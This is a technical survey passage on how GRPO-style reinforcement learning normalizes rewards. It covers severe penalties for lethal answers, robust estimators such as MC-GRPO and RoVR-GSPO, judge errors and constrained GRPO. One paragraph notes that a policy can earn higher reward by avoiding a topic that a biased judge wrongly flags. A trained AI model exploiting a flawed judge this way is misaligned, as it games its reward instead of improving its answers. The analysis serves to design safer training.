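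Ye and colleagues tested the theorem on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter language model. The model searched dated news articles to predict events from a prediction market, with 16 attempts per group. The runs in each pair differed only in the division. The table gives Brier scores, which add up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2.

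| Reward used in training | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithm, with a floor of −6.9 | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Accuracy in picking the most likely outcome did not differ significantly between the runs in either pair.

Roughly half of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers, which received the worst score. The run that divided by the standard deviation produced 121 of them among 3,188 forecasts, while the run without the division produced 3. The second row is a cleaner comparison because its two runs had similar numbers of unusable answers (10 and 13), and it shows a gap of the same size. The evidence appears to rest on one training run per setting, but it agrees with the much smaller experiments by Bereket and Leskovec.

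Work on answer length shows the same loss of severity more directly. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) rewards correct answers and deducts more for longer ones, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets the strength of the deduction. If every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$. The shortest answer then gets a normalized advantage of

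$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3,$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. In the experiment, the division made answers rapidly shorter and reduced accuracy as well. The method therefore leaves it out.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with graded rewards. In a diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward rose faster and peaked higher without division by the standard deviation. The comparison used the training reward itself, so it is weaker evidence about answer quality.

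### Shared and individual bad outcomes

The forecasting experiments only partly resemble the problem of rare harm, because one random event determines the reward of every forecast in a group. When an unlikely outcome occurs, all the confident forecasts score badly, and dividing by the group's standard deviation reduces the weight of the whole group. Within the group, the most overconfident forecast still gets a proportionally larger penalty than a mildly overconfident one.

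A lethal recommendation usually changes only its own reward, not those of the other seven answers. Dividing by the standard deviation then caps the penalty on the lethal answer and shrinks the differences among the others. Omitting the division restores the correct average update in both cases, because the proof that subtracting the group mean only rescales the average gradient applies to either kind of reward.

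The experiments provide much less evidence about stability. The CRISPR data had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and the worst possible rewards in the two studies were −4.6 and −6.9. Subtracting the group mean also removes most of the loss that an unlucky outcome causes for every forecast in the group. A one-in-ten-thousand answer with a reward of −1000 is rarer and far more extreme, and its penalty falls on a single answer. The success of mean-only training in forecasting therefore doesn't show that it would work with such a penalty.

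Changing the divisor doesn't help when every answer in a group is equally harmful. Suppose the usual drug would kill a particular patient because of an allergy, and all eight answers recommend it. If each gets a reward of −1000, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero under GRPO and all three alternatives.

### How one group comes to dominate a batch

When the group in the running example includes a lethal answer with a reward of −1000, its mean reward is −124.6. Without division by the standard deviation, the lethal answer gets an advantage of −875, and the seven ordinary answers get advantages from +124.8 for the worst to +125.3 for the best. Training therefore strongly reinforces all seven simply because they appeared beside a lethal one.

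These accidental pushes average out over many groups, but a single batch may contain only one such group. Suppose that every answer's gradient has about the same length and that different answers' gradients are nearly at right angles. The affected group's contribution is then about 2,200 times as long as an ordinary group's and, in a batch of 256 groups, about 140 times as long as the other 255 combined. Even if those 255 contributions all pointed in the same direction, their total would be only about a ninth as long as the affected group's.

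A better baseline would help only a little. If the baseline were the prompt's true expected reward, the ordinary answers would have advantages near zero instead of +125. But the seven advantages of +125 account for only one eighth of the group's sum of squared advantages. The rest comes from the lethal answer, whose large negative advantage is what a developer who sets a penalty of 1,000 intends.

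The variance of the rewards shows how the problem grows. With probability $1-q$, an answer is ordinary and its reward varies around $m$ with variance $s^2$. With probability $q$, the reward is $m-D$. The total variance is the average variance within the two kinds of answer plus the variance between them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=(1-q)s^2+q(1-q)D^2\approx s^2+qD^2.$$

Doubling the penalty doubles its average effect, $qD$, but quadruples the variance it adds. The added variance equals the ordinary variance when $D=s/\sqrt q$, so a penalty of that size doubles the total variance. The table uses the ordinary spread, $s=0.159$.

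| Catastrophe rate $q$ | Variance with $D=1000$, relative to ordinary answers alone | Penalty that doubles the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 400,000 times | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | about 40,000 times | 5.0 |
| 0.0001 | about 4,000 times | 15.9 |

Based on the last column, a developer facing a catastrophe rate of one in 10,000 could reasonably skip dividing by the standard deviation and use a penalty of 16. That would double the variance but give an effective penalty 38 times as large as GRPO's 0.42. With a penalty of 1,000, training would need roughly 4,000 times as many answers to estimate the direction of ordinary improvement as precisely as before.

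A larger penalty also doesn't make the estimate of harm more reliable. Both the average push against catastrophes and the random variation in that push are proportional to $D$, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio depends on how many catastrophic answers the batch contains, which is 0.2 on average for 2,048 answers at $q=0.0001$.

The same formula applies to scoring errors. If the judge wrongly gives the catastrophic reward to a fraction $f$ of ordinary answers, regardless of their quality, the errors add about $fD^2$ to the variance. If most catastrophic rewards are given by mistake, those mistakes cause most of the added variance.

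### What clipping and the optimizer do to a large penalty

If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold $c$, training software commonly scales the gradient down to length $c$. This step, called gradient-norm clipping, is separate from GRPO's clip on probability ratios. Ye and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0 when they reproduced OpenForecaster, an earlier forecasting method, without dividing by the standard deviation.

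Gradient-norm clipping prevents a single step from wrecking the policy, but it also brings back the ceiling on the penalty. Suppose the threshold is five times the usual gradient length. A batch containing one catastrophic answer with a reward of −1000 has a gradient about 140 times the usual length, so clipping divides the whole gradient by 28. The 2,040 answers in other groups lose nearly all their influence on the step. The push against the lethal answer shrinks by the same factor, and a reward of −10,000 would produce practically the same step as −1000.

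If most batches are clean, the effective penalty under clipping is about

$$\frac{c}{n_0}\,s\sqrt N,$$

where $n_0$ is the usual gradient length. With a threshold of five times that length, this is about 36. With the threshold set at the usual length, it is 7.2, the same as for a batch-wide standard deviation. A developer who removes the division but keeps a tight gradient clip has therefore moved the ceiling from the group to the batch. That is an improvement by a factor of 17, but most of the intended penalty is still missing.

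The Adam optimizer also limits how far one extreme gradient can move a parameter. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the decay rates Ye and colleagues used for the two averages, 0.9 and 0.95, a gradient far larger than those at neighboring steps moves a parameter by at most about 5.8 times the learning rate in total, however large it is. If a catastrophic output made every parameter's gradient 140 times its usual size, the average of the squares would also shrink ordinary updates for more than a hundred steps. Clipping the gradient first avoids most of that slowdown.

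Developers can also use separate signals for harm and ordinary quality to keep one from overwhelming the other. With a single combined reward, they have to choose between a weakened penalty for harm and one that disrupts the batches in which it appears.

### The case for dividing

Dividing by the standard deviation also has advantages, at least for mathematics. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* bases its argument on curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the objective changes as the parameters move. Long steps are safer where the slope changes slowly. For right-or-wrong rewards with success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the paper proves that the curvature is at most proportional to this within the distance covered by one GRPO step. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives longer steps on prompts where long steps are safe.

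The convergence proof assumes exact gradients, a simple log-linear policy, one correct answer per question, and prompts that don't interfere with one another. Under those assumptions, GRPO has a better guarantee than the mean-only method if 2.5 times the average standard deviation is below 1. In training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, that quantity ended at 0.28 on easier problems and 0.45 on harder ones.

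The same runs compared three ways of scaling the advantage. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over three random seeds.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easier problems | GSM8K, harder problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

All three methods used the learning rate that worked best without a divisor, which makes the result for GRPO more convincing. The benefit appeared only after about 100 steps, once success rates differed widely between problems. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 68 percent of its training problems finished between 85.4 and 86.1 percent with all three methods, too close to rank them. After training on a harder problem set, a single run with the group standard deviation scored about six points higher than the mean-only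 version on a separate competition test.

The curvature argument does not justify the divisor that GRPO uses after a catastrophe. Applying the paper's basic bound to one lethal answer gives a curvature of at most a constant times $Dq(1-q)$, which is about 0.1 for $D=1000$ and $q=0.0001$, compared with 0.25 for a mathematics problem that the policy solves half the time. By this measure, the medication prompt doesn't need an especially short step. Yet GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 331 for a group that contains the lethal answer and 0.5 for an evenly split mathematics group. The reason for caution is that a group containing the lethal answer is a very noisy sample, and a theory with exact gradients leaves out sampling noise.

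Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found that leaving out the batch-wide standard deviation made training more stable and more effective on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using groups of eight. On easy problems, most rewards soon became equal and the standard deviation fell close to zero, so dividing by it greatly magnified the gradients. Rewards stayed more varied on hard problems.

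Liu and colleagues also compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's, subtracting the group mean in both cases. The batch's standard deviation worked better for models without earlier instruction training. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. Leaving out the division improved training on their easy problems, where almost every answer earns the same reward. Safety prompts are similar in that respect, but none of the rewards they tested included a severe penalty.

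Other comparisons found almost no effect. *Magistral* compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the minibatch's, and not dividing at all. It found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of answer length, and used the minibatch version. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent with two random seeds, and standard GRPO reached 52.6 percent with one. The difference between the methods is no larger than the variation between seeds.

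These null results have little bearing on rare harm. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, GRPO's divisor can change the relative weight of two groups that each contain both right and wrong answers by a factor of at most about 1.5. But one lethal answer with a reward of −1000 would make its group's divisor about 2,200 times as large as that of a medication group with no lethal answer.

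## Robust estimators and whether a catastrophe is an outlier

Robust statistics offers replacements for the mean and standard deviation that barely change when a few values are extreme. But much of the field deals with samples that contain errors, and the reward for a correctly scored lethal answer is not an error.

### Estimators that limit the effect of extreme values

Much of the theory starts from Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992). Huber assumed that most observations come from a normal distribution and a small fraction come from an unknown one. The goal is to estimate the center of the normal distribution.

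The usual measure of robustness is the breakdown point. *Breakdown and Groups* defines it for a finite sample as the smallest fraction of observations that can move the estimate arbitrarily far when altered. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work in 1968 and the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. The mean of eight rewards has a breakdown point of 1/8, because altering one reward is enough.

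The median, or middle value, is much harder to move. Suppose the running group gains a ninth answer, with a reward of 0.4, so that it has a single middle value. With the catastrophe at −10, the rewards in order are −10, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The median is 0.4 and the mean is −0.71. Lowering the catastrophe to −1000 leaves the median at 0.4 but drops the mean to −111. At least five of the nine rewards would have to change to move the median arbitrarily far.

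The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the corresponding robust measure of spread. It is the median of the observations' distances from their median. In this group, the distances in order are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 10.4, so the MAD is 0.1, while the standard deviation is 3.3.

M-estimators lie between the mean and the median. They choose the center $y$ that minimizes a total loss over the distances $d=r_i-y$. Huber's loss, as given in *Robust estimators*, is

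$$\rho_c(d)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 d^2 & \text{if } |d|\le c,\\ c|d|-\tfrac12c^2 & \text{if } |d|>c.\end{cases}$$

Each reward pulls on the center in proportion to its distance from it, up to a maximum of $c$. A very large $c$ gives the mean, and a $c$ close to zero gives the median. With $c=0.2$, the center of the nine rewards is 0.417 whether the catastrophic reward is −1, −10 or −1000. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) showed that M-estimators with a symmetric loss have a breakdown point of one half if the pull is bounded and never decreases with distance.

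Median-of-means splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If the nine rewards were split into three blocks of three, the block averages might be 0.30, 0.47 and −2.9, making the estimate 0.30. A single catastrophe distorts only one block's average, but two catastrophes in different blocks would distort the estimate.

### The same formula with two different targets

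The policy's rewards fit Huber's description, with the catastrophic answers as the second distribution. Huber estimates the center of the main distribution, which corresponds to the average ordinary reward $m$, whereas policy gradient training should improve the mean of the whole mixture, $m-qD$. For the medication prompt with $q=0.001$ and $D=1000$, $m$ is 0.46 and $m-qD$ is −0.54.

If the low scores are grading errors, 0.46 is the right answer and the second distribution is contamination. If they belong to lethal answers, 0.46 leaves out the harm the developer wants to reduce. The rewards are the same in both cases, so it is impossible to determine from them alone which target is right.

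Statisticians distinguish the two situations. Loh's lecture slides *Robust statistics* (2023) list adversarial contamination and heavy-tailed distributions as separate topics. With heavy tails, every observation is genuine and the target is still the overall mean. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) applies this approach to a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with occasionally extreme rewards. The paper uses median-of-means and an estimator that Catoni introduced in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010).

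Catoni's estimator is the value $y$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\big(\alpha(r_i-y)\big)=0,\qquad \psi(x)=\log\!\big(1+x+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\big)\ \text{for } x\ge 0,$$

with $\psi(-x)=-\psi(x)$. The pull of a distant reward grows only logarithmically, but it never stops growing. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a formula for $\alpha$ that depends on the variance and on the desired confidence. For the nine rewards with a catastrophe at −1000, using the true variance and an error probability of at most 5 percent on each side, the estimate is about −41. That is closer to the true −0.54 than the sample mean of −111, but still useless as a description of the prompt.

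The guarantees explain why small groups do so badly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Lugosi and Mendelson show, median-of-means is within

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true mean if the number of blocks is $8\log(1/\delta)$, rounded up. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distribution and $n$ is the sample size. For 95 percent confidence, that means 24 blocks of at least two answers each, so groups of eight or 16 are too small. With 72 answers from the medication prompt, the permitted error is about 36, while the catastrophes change the true mean by only 1.

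No estimator could do much better. Lugosi and Mendelson prove this with two distributions that almost always give zero, but rarely give a large number, which is positive for one distribution and equally large but negative for the other. When every draw in the sample is zero, any estimator must return the same answer for both distributions, so it is wrong for at least one. A group with no catastrophic output poses the same problem, because its rewards carry no information about $D$.

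### What a robust baseline does and does not assume

The argument for using robust statistics in GRPO is that the advantage is meant to compare an answer with what the policy usually produces for that prompt. One extreme reward pulls the mean of a small group away from that usual level, which gives some ordinary answers advantages with the wrong sign. Using the median instead keeps the signs right, because one extreme reward hardly moves it.

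The argument so far holds whether or not the extreme reward is correct. Even if the eighth answer really is lethal, the dosage answer that earned 0.2 is worse than most of the other answers in its group, and GRPO is wrong to reinforce it. But a method that also limits the push against the extreme answer itself relies on an unstated assumption that the extreme score is contamination. If the answer is a catastrophe and was scored correctly, this limit removes the signal against producing it.

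A theorem by Li, Tian and colleagues makes the distinction precise. Suppose the baseline $B_i$ and the scale $S_i$ for answer $i$ depend only on the *other* answers in the group, and the advantage is $(r_i-B_i)/S_i$. If the software takes one step per batch, the average update for a prompt is then

$$w\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r],$$

where $w$ is the average of $1/S_i$, a positive number that must be finite. The baseline drops out of the average, as it does in the ordinary policy gradient, whether it is a mean, a median or any other estimator.

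A robust baseline therefore does not weaken the penalty for a true catastrophe. On the medication prompt, using $m$ instead of the true expected reward as a fixed baseline would raise the average squared advantage by only 0.1 percent.

The theorem also shows that GRPO's ceiling comes from including an answer in its own standard deviation. If the advantage of the catastrophe at −10 is computed from the mean and standard deviation of the other eight rewards, which are 0.45 and 0.15, it is −70 instead of −2.83. On average, the effective penalty is then the full $D$. However, the divisor can be nearly zero when the other rewards are all equal, which gives such prompts enormous weight.

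### MC-GRPO

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, replaces both of GRPO's statistics with robust ones. The method samples $G+1$ answers, where $G$ is even, and computes

$$b=\operatorname{median}(r_1,\dots,r_{G+1}),\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-b}{\operatorname{MAD}(r)+\varepsilon},$$

where

$$\operatorname{MAD}(r)=\operatorname{median}\big(|r_1-b|,\dots,|r_{G+1}-b|\big)$$

and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The answer at the median has an advantage of zero, so the software drops it and computes gradients for the other $G$.

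Kim first measured how often small groups give an answer the wrong sign. The model wrote 128 answers to each of 250 prompts, which gave a reference sign for every answer. For each prompt, Kim then drew 20 random subsets of each size (2, 4 and 8 answers) and counted how often an answer's sign relative to the subset's baseline disagreed with its reference sign. In all three combinations of model and dataset, disagreements were most common in subsets of 2 and 4, and a median baseline produced fewer of them than a mean baseline.

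These measurements are hard to interpret. The usual median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so the benefit that Kim reports for pairs must come from a different convention or an additional answer. Kim's accuracy reward on the Math-500 benchmark is either 2 or 0, and the mean of a group containing both always lies between them, so it can't reverse the sign of any advantage. The disagreements there would have to come from an additional formatting bonus or from unanimous groups, where every advantage is zero.

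To test whether wrong signs do harm, Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) with groups of eight and reversed the signs of a randomly chosen fraction of the advantages. Final accuracy fell steadily as the fraction rose, and reversing 5 percent lowered it by about 4 percentage points. The experiment probably overstates the harm from a noisy baseline, which mostly flips the sign for answers whose rewards are close to the baseline and whose advantages are therefore small.

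The table gives final accuracy with GRPO and then with MC-GRPO.

| Model and dataset | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9 → 83.5 | 81.3 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 76.6 → 77.9 | 77.3 → 79.7 | 79.0 → 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Math-500 | 65.0 → 68.6 | 67.8 → 70.2 | 70.0 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Math-500 | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 82.8 | 80.2 → 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-500 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 74.4 → 76.6 | 75.8 → 77.0 |

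MC-GRPO did at least as well everywhere, and the gains were usually largest in the smallest groups. The additional answer does not explain the gains. In a control on Qwen3-1.7B, Kim sampled $G+1$ answers, kept the mean as the baseline and dropped the answer with the smallest advantage. The control scored 79.7, 80.4 and 83.3 percent for the three group sizes, well below MC-GRPO at the two smaller sizes. But Kim's main results list four sampled answers for the $G=2$ run on this model, while the control lists three for the same score, so the comparison at that size may not be fair.

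Kim also used the median as the baseline in Dr. GRPO, which has no divisor, so this tests the median without the MAD. The change raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons, by up to 6.2 points, so much of the benefit may come from the median alone.

None of the experiments included a severe penalty. The closest would be a test with a more finely graded reward, but Kim writes in the caption of its table that the numbers are placeholders.

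### What the MAD does to a catastrophe

Kim presents the method as protection against unusual rewards, mainly unusually high ones. Its effect on a catastrophic answer is the opposite of suppression. In the group of nine, the median is 0.4 and the MAD is 0.1, so the catastrophe at −10 has an advantage of

$$\frac{-10-0.4}{0.1}=-104,$$

ignoring $\varepsilon$. Under GRPO it would be −2.83. The ordinary answers' advantages range from −2 for the reward of 0.2 to +3 for the reward of 0.7, so they keep their signs and their order. At −1000, the catastrophic advantage is −10,004 and the others don't change.

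For a true catastrophe, dividing by the MAD is close to what the developer intended. It scales the penalty and the ordinary differences by the same small number, so the effective penalty is roughly $D$. But if the grading program crashed and returned −1000 for a good answer, dividing by the MAD is far worse than GRPO.

A second problem arises when most rewards tie. If more than half of the answers have the same reward, that reward is the median, more than half of the distances are zero, and the MAD is exactly zero. Suppose eight refusals earn 1 and a ninth earns 0.99 because of clumsy wording. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the clumsy refusal gets an advantage of

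$$\frac{0.99-1}{0.0001}=-100,$$

almost the same as the lethal answer scored −10. A lethal answer scored −1000 among eight perfect refusals would get about −10 million. The tiny constant, which has nothing to do with harm, now decides how much the safety prompt matters relative to every other prompt.

Such ties are normal, because in any group of odd size with only two reward levels, more than half the answers share the same reward and the MAD is zero. A direct implementation of Kim's formula would therefore divide by $\varepsilon$ alone in every Math-500 group where all the answers earn the same formatting bonus. If nearly all groups are like this, the optimizer can cancel most of the shared factor of $1/\varepsilon$. In a mixed batch, a few groups with a nonzero MAD would get weights thousands of times smaller than the rest.

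*CARE What Fails* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar option for training models on questions about images. This option pairs the MAD with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values at both ends before averaging. The paper's method typically compares one correct answer with four wrong ones, so the MAD would be zero whenever the wrong answers all earn the same reward.

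### Why a shared scale forces a choice

The figure of −104 is an instance of a general result, Proposition 2.2 in the paper by Li, Tian and colleagues. The proposition covers any method that subtracts a robust center $m_\Delta$ from every reward and divides the results by the same scale $d_\Delta$. When one reward in the group shifts by $\Delta$, the center stays within fixed limits however large the shift.

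The shifted answer is then roughly $\Delta$ from the center, while the other answers stay at fixed distances. If the scale $d_\Delta$ also stays within fixed limits, as the MAD does in the running group, the shifted answer's advantage is about $\Delta/d_\Delta$ and grows without limit. That advantage stays bounded only if the scale grows at least in proportion to $|\Delta|$. But the other answers' fixed distances are divided by the same scale, so their advantages all shrink to zero, as do the differences among them.

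Replacing the mean with a robust center therefore isn't enough if the scale is the root mean square (RMS) distance from that center. The extreme advantage then approaches $\sqrt G$ in size instead of $\sqrt{G-1}$, and the contrast vanishes as it does in GRPO.

The method that Li, Tian and colleagues propose, RoVR-GSPO, avoids the choice by changing the distances before it scales them. Each distance $u$ from the robust center goes through the map

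$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}.$$

The mapping barely changes small distances, with an error of at most $|u|^3/(2\kappa^2)$, and no mapped distance exceeds $\kappa$ in size. With $\kappa=1$, an ordinary distance of 0.2 becomes 0.196, while distances of −10 and −1000 become −0.995 and −1.000. The method then divides by the RMS of the mapped distances, with a small floor $s_{\min}$ to prevent division by zero.

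The next table shows the results of five methods on the group of nine. The last row uses $\kappa=1$ and a single M-estimate as the center. The "gap" is the difference in advantage between the answers that earned 0.7 and 0.2.

| Method | Catastrophe at −10 | Catastrophe at −1000 | Gap, at −10 | Gap, at −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.83 | −2.83 | 0.15 | 0.0016 |
| Mean and standard deviation of the other answers | −70 | −6,670 | 0.17 | 0.0017 |
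| Median and MAD | −104 | −10,004 | 5 | 5 |
| Median only | −10.4 | −1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bounded map | −2.64 | −2.64 | 1.26 | 1.25 |

The bounded map preserves much of the contrast between ordinary outputs but none of the difference in severity between −10 and −1000. Its effective penalty on the medication prompt is about 0.4, by the same calculation as for GRPO. Switching from GRPO to this map would not help a developer make a penalty of 1,000 count.

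### The contamination test and the training results

Li, Tian and colleagues tested the map on saved scores from a learned reward model, without retraining a policy. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers, shifted one reward in each group up or down, and measured how much contrast remained among the other 15. The largest shift was 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved rewards, or more than 100 times the typical spread within a group.

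| Method | Growth of the scale | Contrast retained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO normalization | 27.4 times | 0.036 |
| Robust center only | 28.2 times | 0.035 |
| Robust center with bounded map | 1.9 times | 0.520 |

The robust center resisted the shift as intended, moving by only 0.06 while the mean moved by a full standard deviation of the saved rewards. But using the robust center alone preserved no more contrast than ordinary normalization, as the proposition predicts.

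The bounded map still lost almost half the contrast because of the choice of $\kappa$. The typical standard deviation within a group was 0.165, so a mapped distance of 1 is an outlier. One such value among 16 raises the RMS from 0.165 to about 0.30, which accounts for most of the growth in scale. A smaller $\kappa$ would preserve more contrast after an error but would also compress the larger differences between ordinary answers.

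In training on mathematics, RoVR-GSPO had a higher average over three runs than GSPO in all 20 comparisons, which covered two models, five benchmarks and two kinds of reward. With a rule-based answer checker, the mean gain was 2.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.3 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. With the learned reward model, the gains were 4.0 and 2.0 points.

The gains were larger with the learned model, as expected if robustness helps against scoring errors, since such a model probably makes more of them. But RoVR-GSPO also combines token probabilities differently. For Qwen3-4B-Base with the learned reward, the robust advantages alone added 1.0 point and the change to token probabilities alone added 2.2. Together they added 4.0 points, about 2.8 of which came from two competition tests with only 70 problems between them. The evidence that robust advantages improve ordinary training is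 therefore positive but limited, and it includes no measurement of harmful behavior.

### Why the full guarantee needs nine answers

RoVR-GSPO estimates its center in two stages. It first finds an M-estimate within each block of rewards, then combines the block estimates using a refined version of a median. A simulation in the same paper shows that the two stages protect against different patterns of error. The researchers divided 128 observations into eight equal blocks and raised 16 of the observations by 8.

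When the 16 errors were spread evenly, two to a block, every block average moved by 1. Median-of-means then had a typical error of 1.01, no better than the plain mean, while the two-stage estimator's error was 0.27. When all 16 errors fell in the same block, median-of-means and the two-stage estimator both limited that block's influence and had an error of 0.12. A single M-estimate over all 128 observations had an error of 0.27 in both cases.

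Protection against both patterns at once takes a minimum number of answers. To outvote $a$ completely corrupted blocks, the estimator needs at least $2a+1$ blocks. To outvote $e$ bad rewards inside each remaining block, every block needs at least $2e+1$ answers. The group must therefore satisfy

$$G\ge(2a+1)(2e+1).$$

With $a=e=1$, this gives three blocks of three, or nine answers. A group of eight is one answer short, so it allows protection against either one bad block or one bad reward in each block, but not both. The published algorithm uses a single M-estimate instead when there are too few answers for the specified protection. This still limits the effect of isolated errors, which are the main concern when a judge scores each answer separately.

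### Matching the estimator to the cause

For isolated scoring errors, the bounded map is the best choice in the table. It limits the push against the wrongly scored answer and lets the policy keep learning from the others. For a correctly scored catastrophe, it is better to subtract only the median, without bounding the distance from it or dividing by the MAD. This keeps the full penalty and, unlike subtracting the mean, avoids reinforcing every ordinary answer in the group. One catastrophe can still dominate the batch, however, and tight gradient clipping would remove much of the penalty.

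Choosing between the two requires evidence from outside the group's statistics. Some of that evidence is easy to collect. For example, a grading program that crashes can report a missing score instead of its lowest value, and the software can then leave that answer out.

A second judging model should check the answers that the first one flags. Suppose again that one answer in 10,000 is lethal and that the first judge wrongly flags one in 1,000, so that only one flag in 11 is correct. If the second judge has the same error rate, makes independent mistakes and recognizes every lethal answer, 99 percent of the answers that both judges flag are lethal. The second check adds little computation, because the first judge flags only about two answers in a batch of 2,048.

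The judges' independence matters more than the second judge's accuracy. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, only 17 percent of the answers that both judges flag are lethal. Two copies of the same model with slightly different instructions could easily share that many errors. A human reviewer, or a program that checks the recommended dose against a reference table, would be more informative than a second copy of the model.

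It also helps to know whether the errors are random or systematic. Errors unrelated to an answer's content add noise but don't push the policy in any direction on average. But if a judge flags harmless answers whenever they mention an overdose, the policy can earn higher rewards by avoiding the subject. If that judge flags five of nine answers, the median becomes the false score, and no estimator in the table can correct it. Reviewing a sample of flagged answers for shared wording would reveal this pattern.

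When an answer's score is in doubt, the software can hold the answer back until someone has checked it, then include it in a later batch. The policy will have changed by then, so the update would need to correct for the change in the answer's probability. But a delay of a few batches is much less damaging than penalizing a good answer by 1,000 or discarding a rare example of real harm.

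## Scoring harm separately from ordinary reward

Once a developer trusts the harm scores, the training software still has to combine them with the ordinary rewards. Developers usually subtract a penalty from each harmful answer's ordinary reward, then standardize the totals within the group. They can instead standardize the ordinary rewards and the harm scores separately before subtracting the harm scores from the rewards. A large penalty then no longer increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

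### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Much of the work on this choice comes from constrained optimization, where the developer limits how often something may happen instead of choosing a penalty for it. Let $R$ be an answer's ordinary reward and $C$ its cost, a number that measures harm. The task is to maximize the average of $R$ while keeping the average of $C$ at or below a limit $d$. The standard approach turns this into a single objective,

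$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d),$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as an adjustable penalty. After each batch, the software compares the observed average cost $\hat c$ with the limit and updates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat c-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a limit of 1 percent, $\eta=0.5$ and violations in 5 percent of answers, $\lambda$ rises by 0.02 per batch. Once violations fall below 1 percent, it starts to fall.

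*Safe RLHF*, an earlier method for language models, scores harm as a cost, separately from reward. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the original goal was to keep the cost of every possible response below zero. That is hard to achieve with a neural network, so researchers limit the average cost instead and train with PPO on $R-\lambda C$. If costs can be negative for very safe answers, those answers can offset rare harmful ones in the average. For example, a policy with a cost of $+1$ on 1 percent of its answers and $-0.5$ on the rest has an average cost of $-0.485$, which is below zero and so meets the limit.

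### How Constrained GRPO works

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt the multiplier to GRPO in four steps.

1. Each rule gets an indicator cost, which is 1 if an answer breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the violation rate, and safe answers cannot offset harmful ones.

2. The weights on the ordinary reward and on the rules come from a softmax function, so they are positive and sum to one. A rule that needs more weight takes it from the others.

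3. After each batch, the software compares each rule's violation rate with its limit and raises or lowers that rule's weight.

4. The software standardizes the reward and each cost separately within the group and combines the results. With standardized values $Z_R$ and $Z_k$, an answer's advantage is $\lambda_R Z_R-\sum_k\lambda_k Z_k$.

The first three steps would work equally well if the software summed first and standardized afterward. To see why the fourth matters, take one rule and a plain multiplier, and let $S=R-\lambda C$ be the combined reward. Write $N_R$ and $N_C$ for the group's policy gradients computed from the centered rewards and the centered costs. If the software sums first, the group's update is

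$$g=\frac{N_R-\lambda N_C}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of $S$ within the group. The multiplier appears in the numerator, where it belongs, but it also changes the denominator. Girgis and colleagues calculate the effect of a small change in $\lambda$ on a fixed group:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda}=-\frac{N_C}{\sigma_S}+\frac{(N_R-\lambda N_C)\operatorname{Cov}(S,C)}{\sigma_S^3}.$$

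The first term strengthens the push against violations, as the developer intends. The second comes from the shared denominator and rescales the whole update, including the part for ordinary quality and, when there are several rules, the parts for all the other rules. The paper's main theorem gives the corresponding result for softmax weights, which are also linked to each other because they must sum to one.

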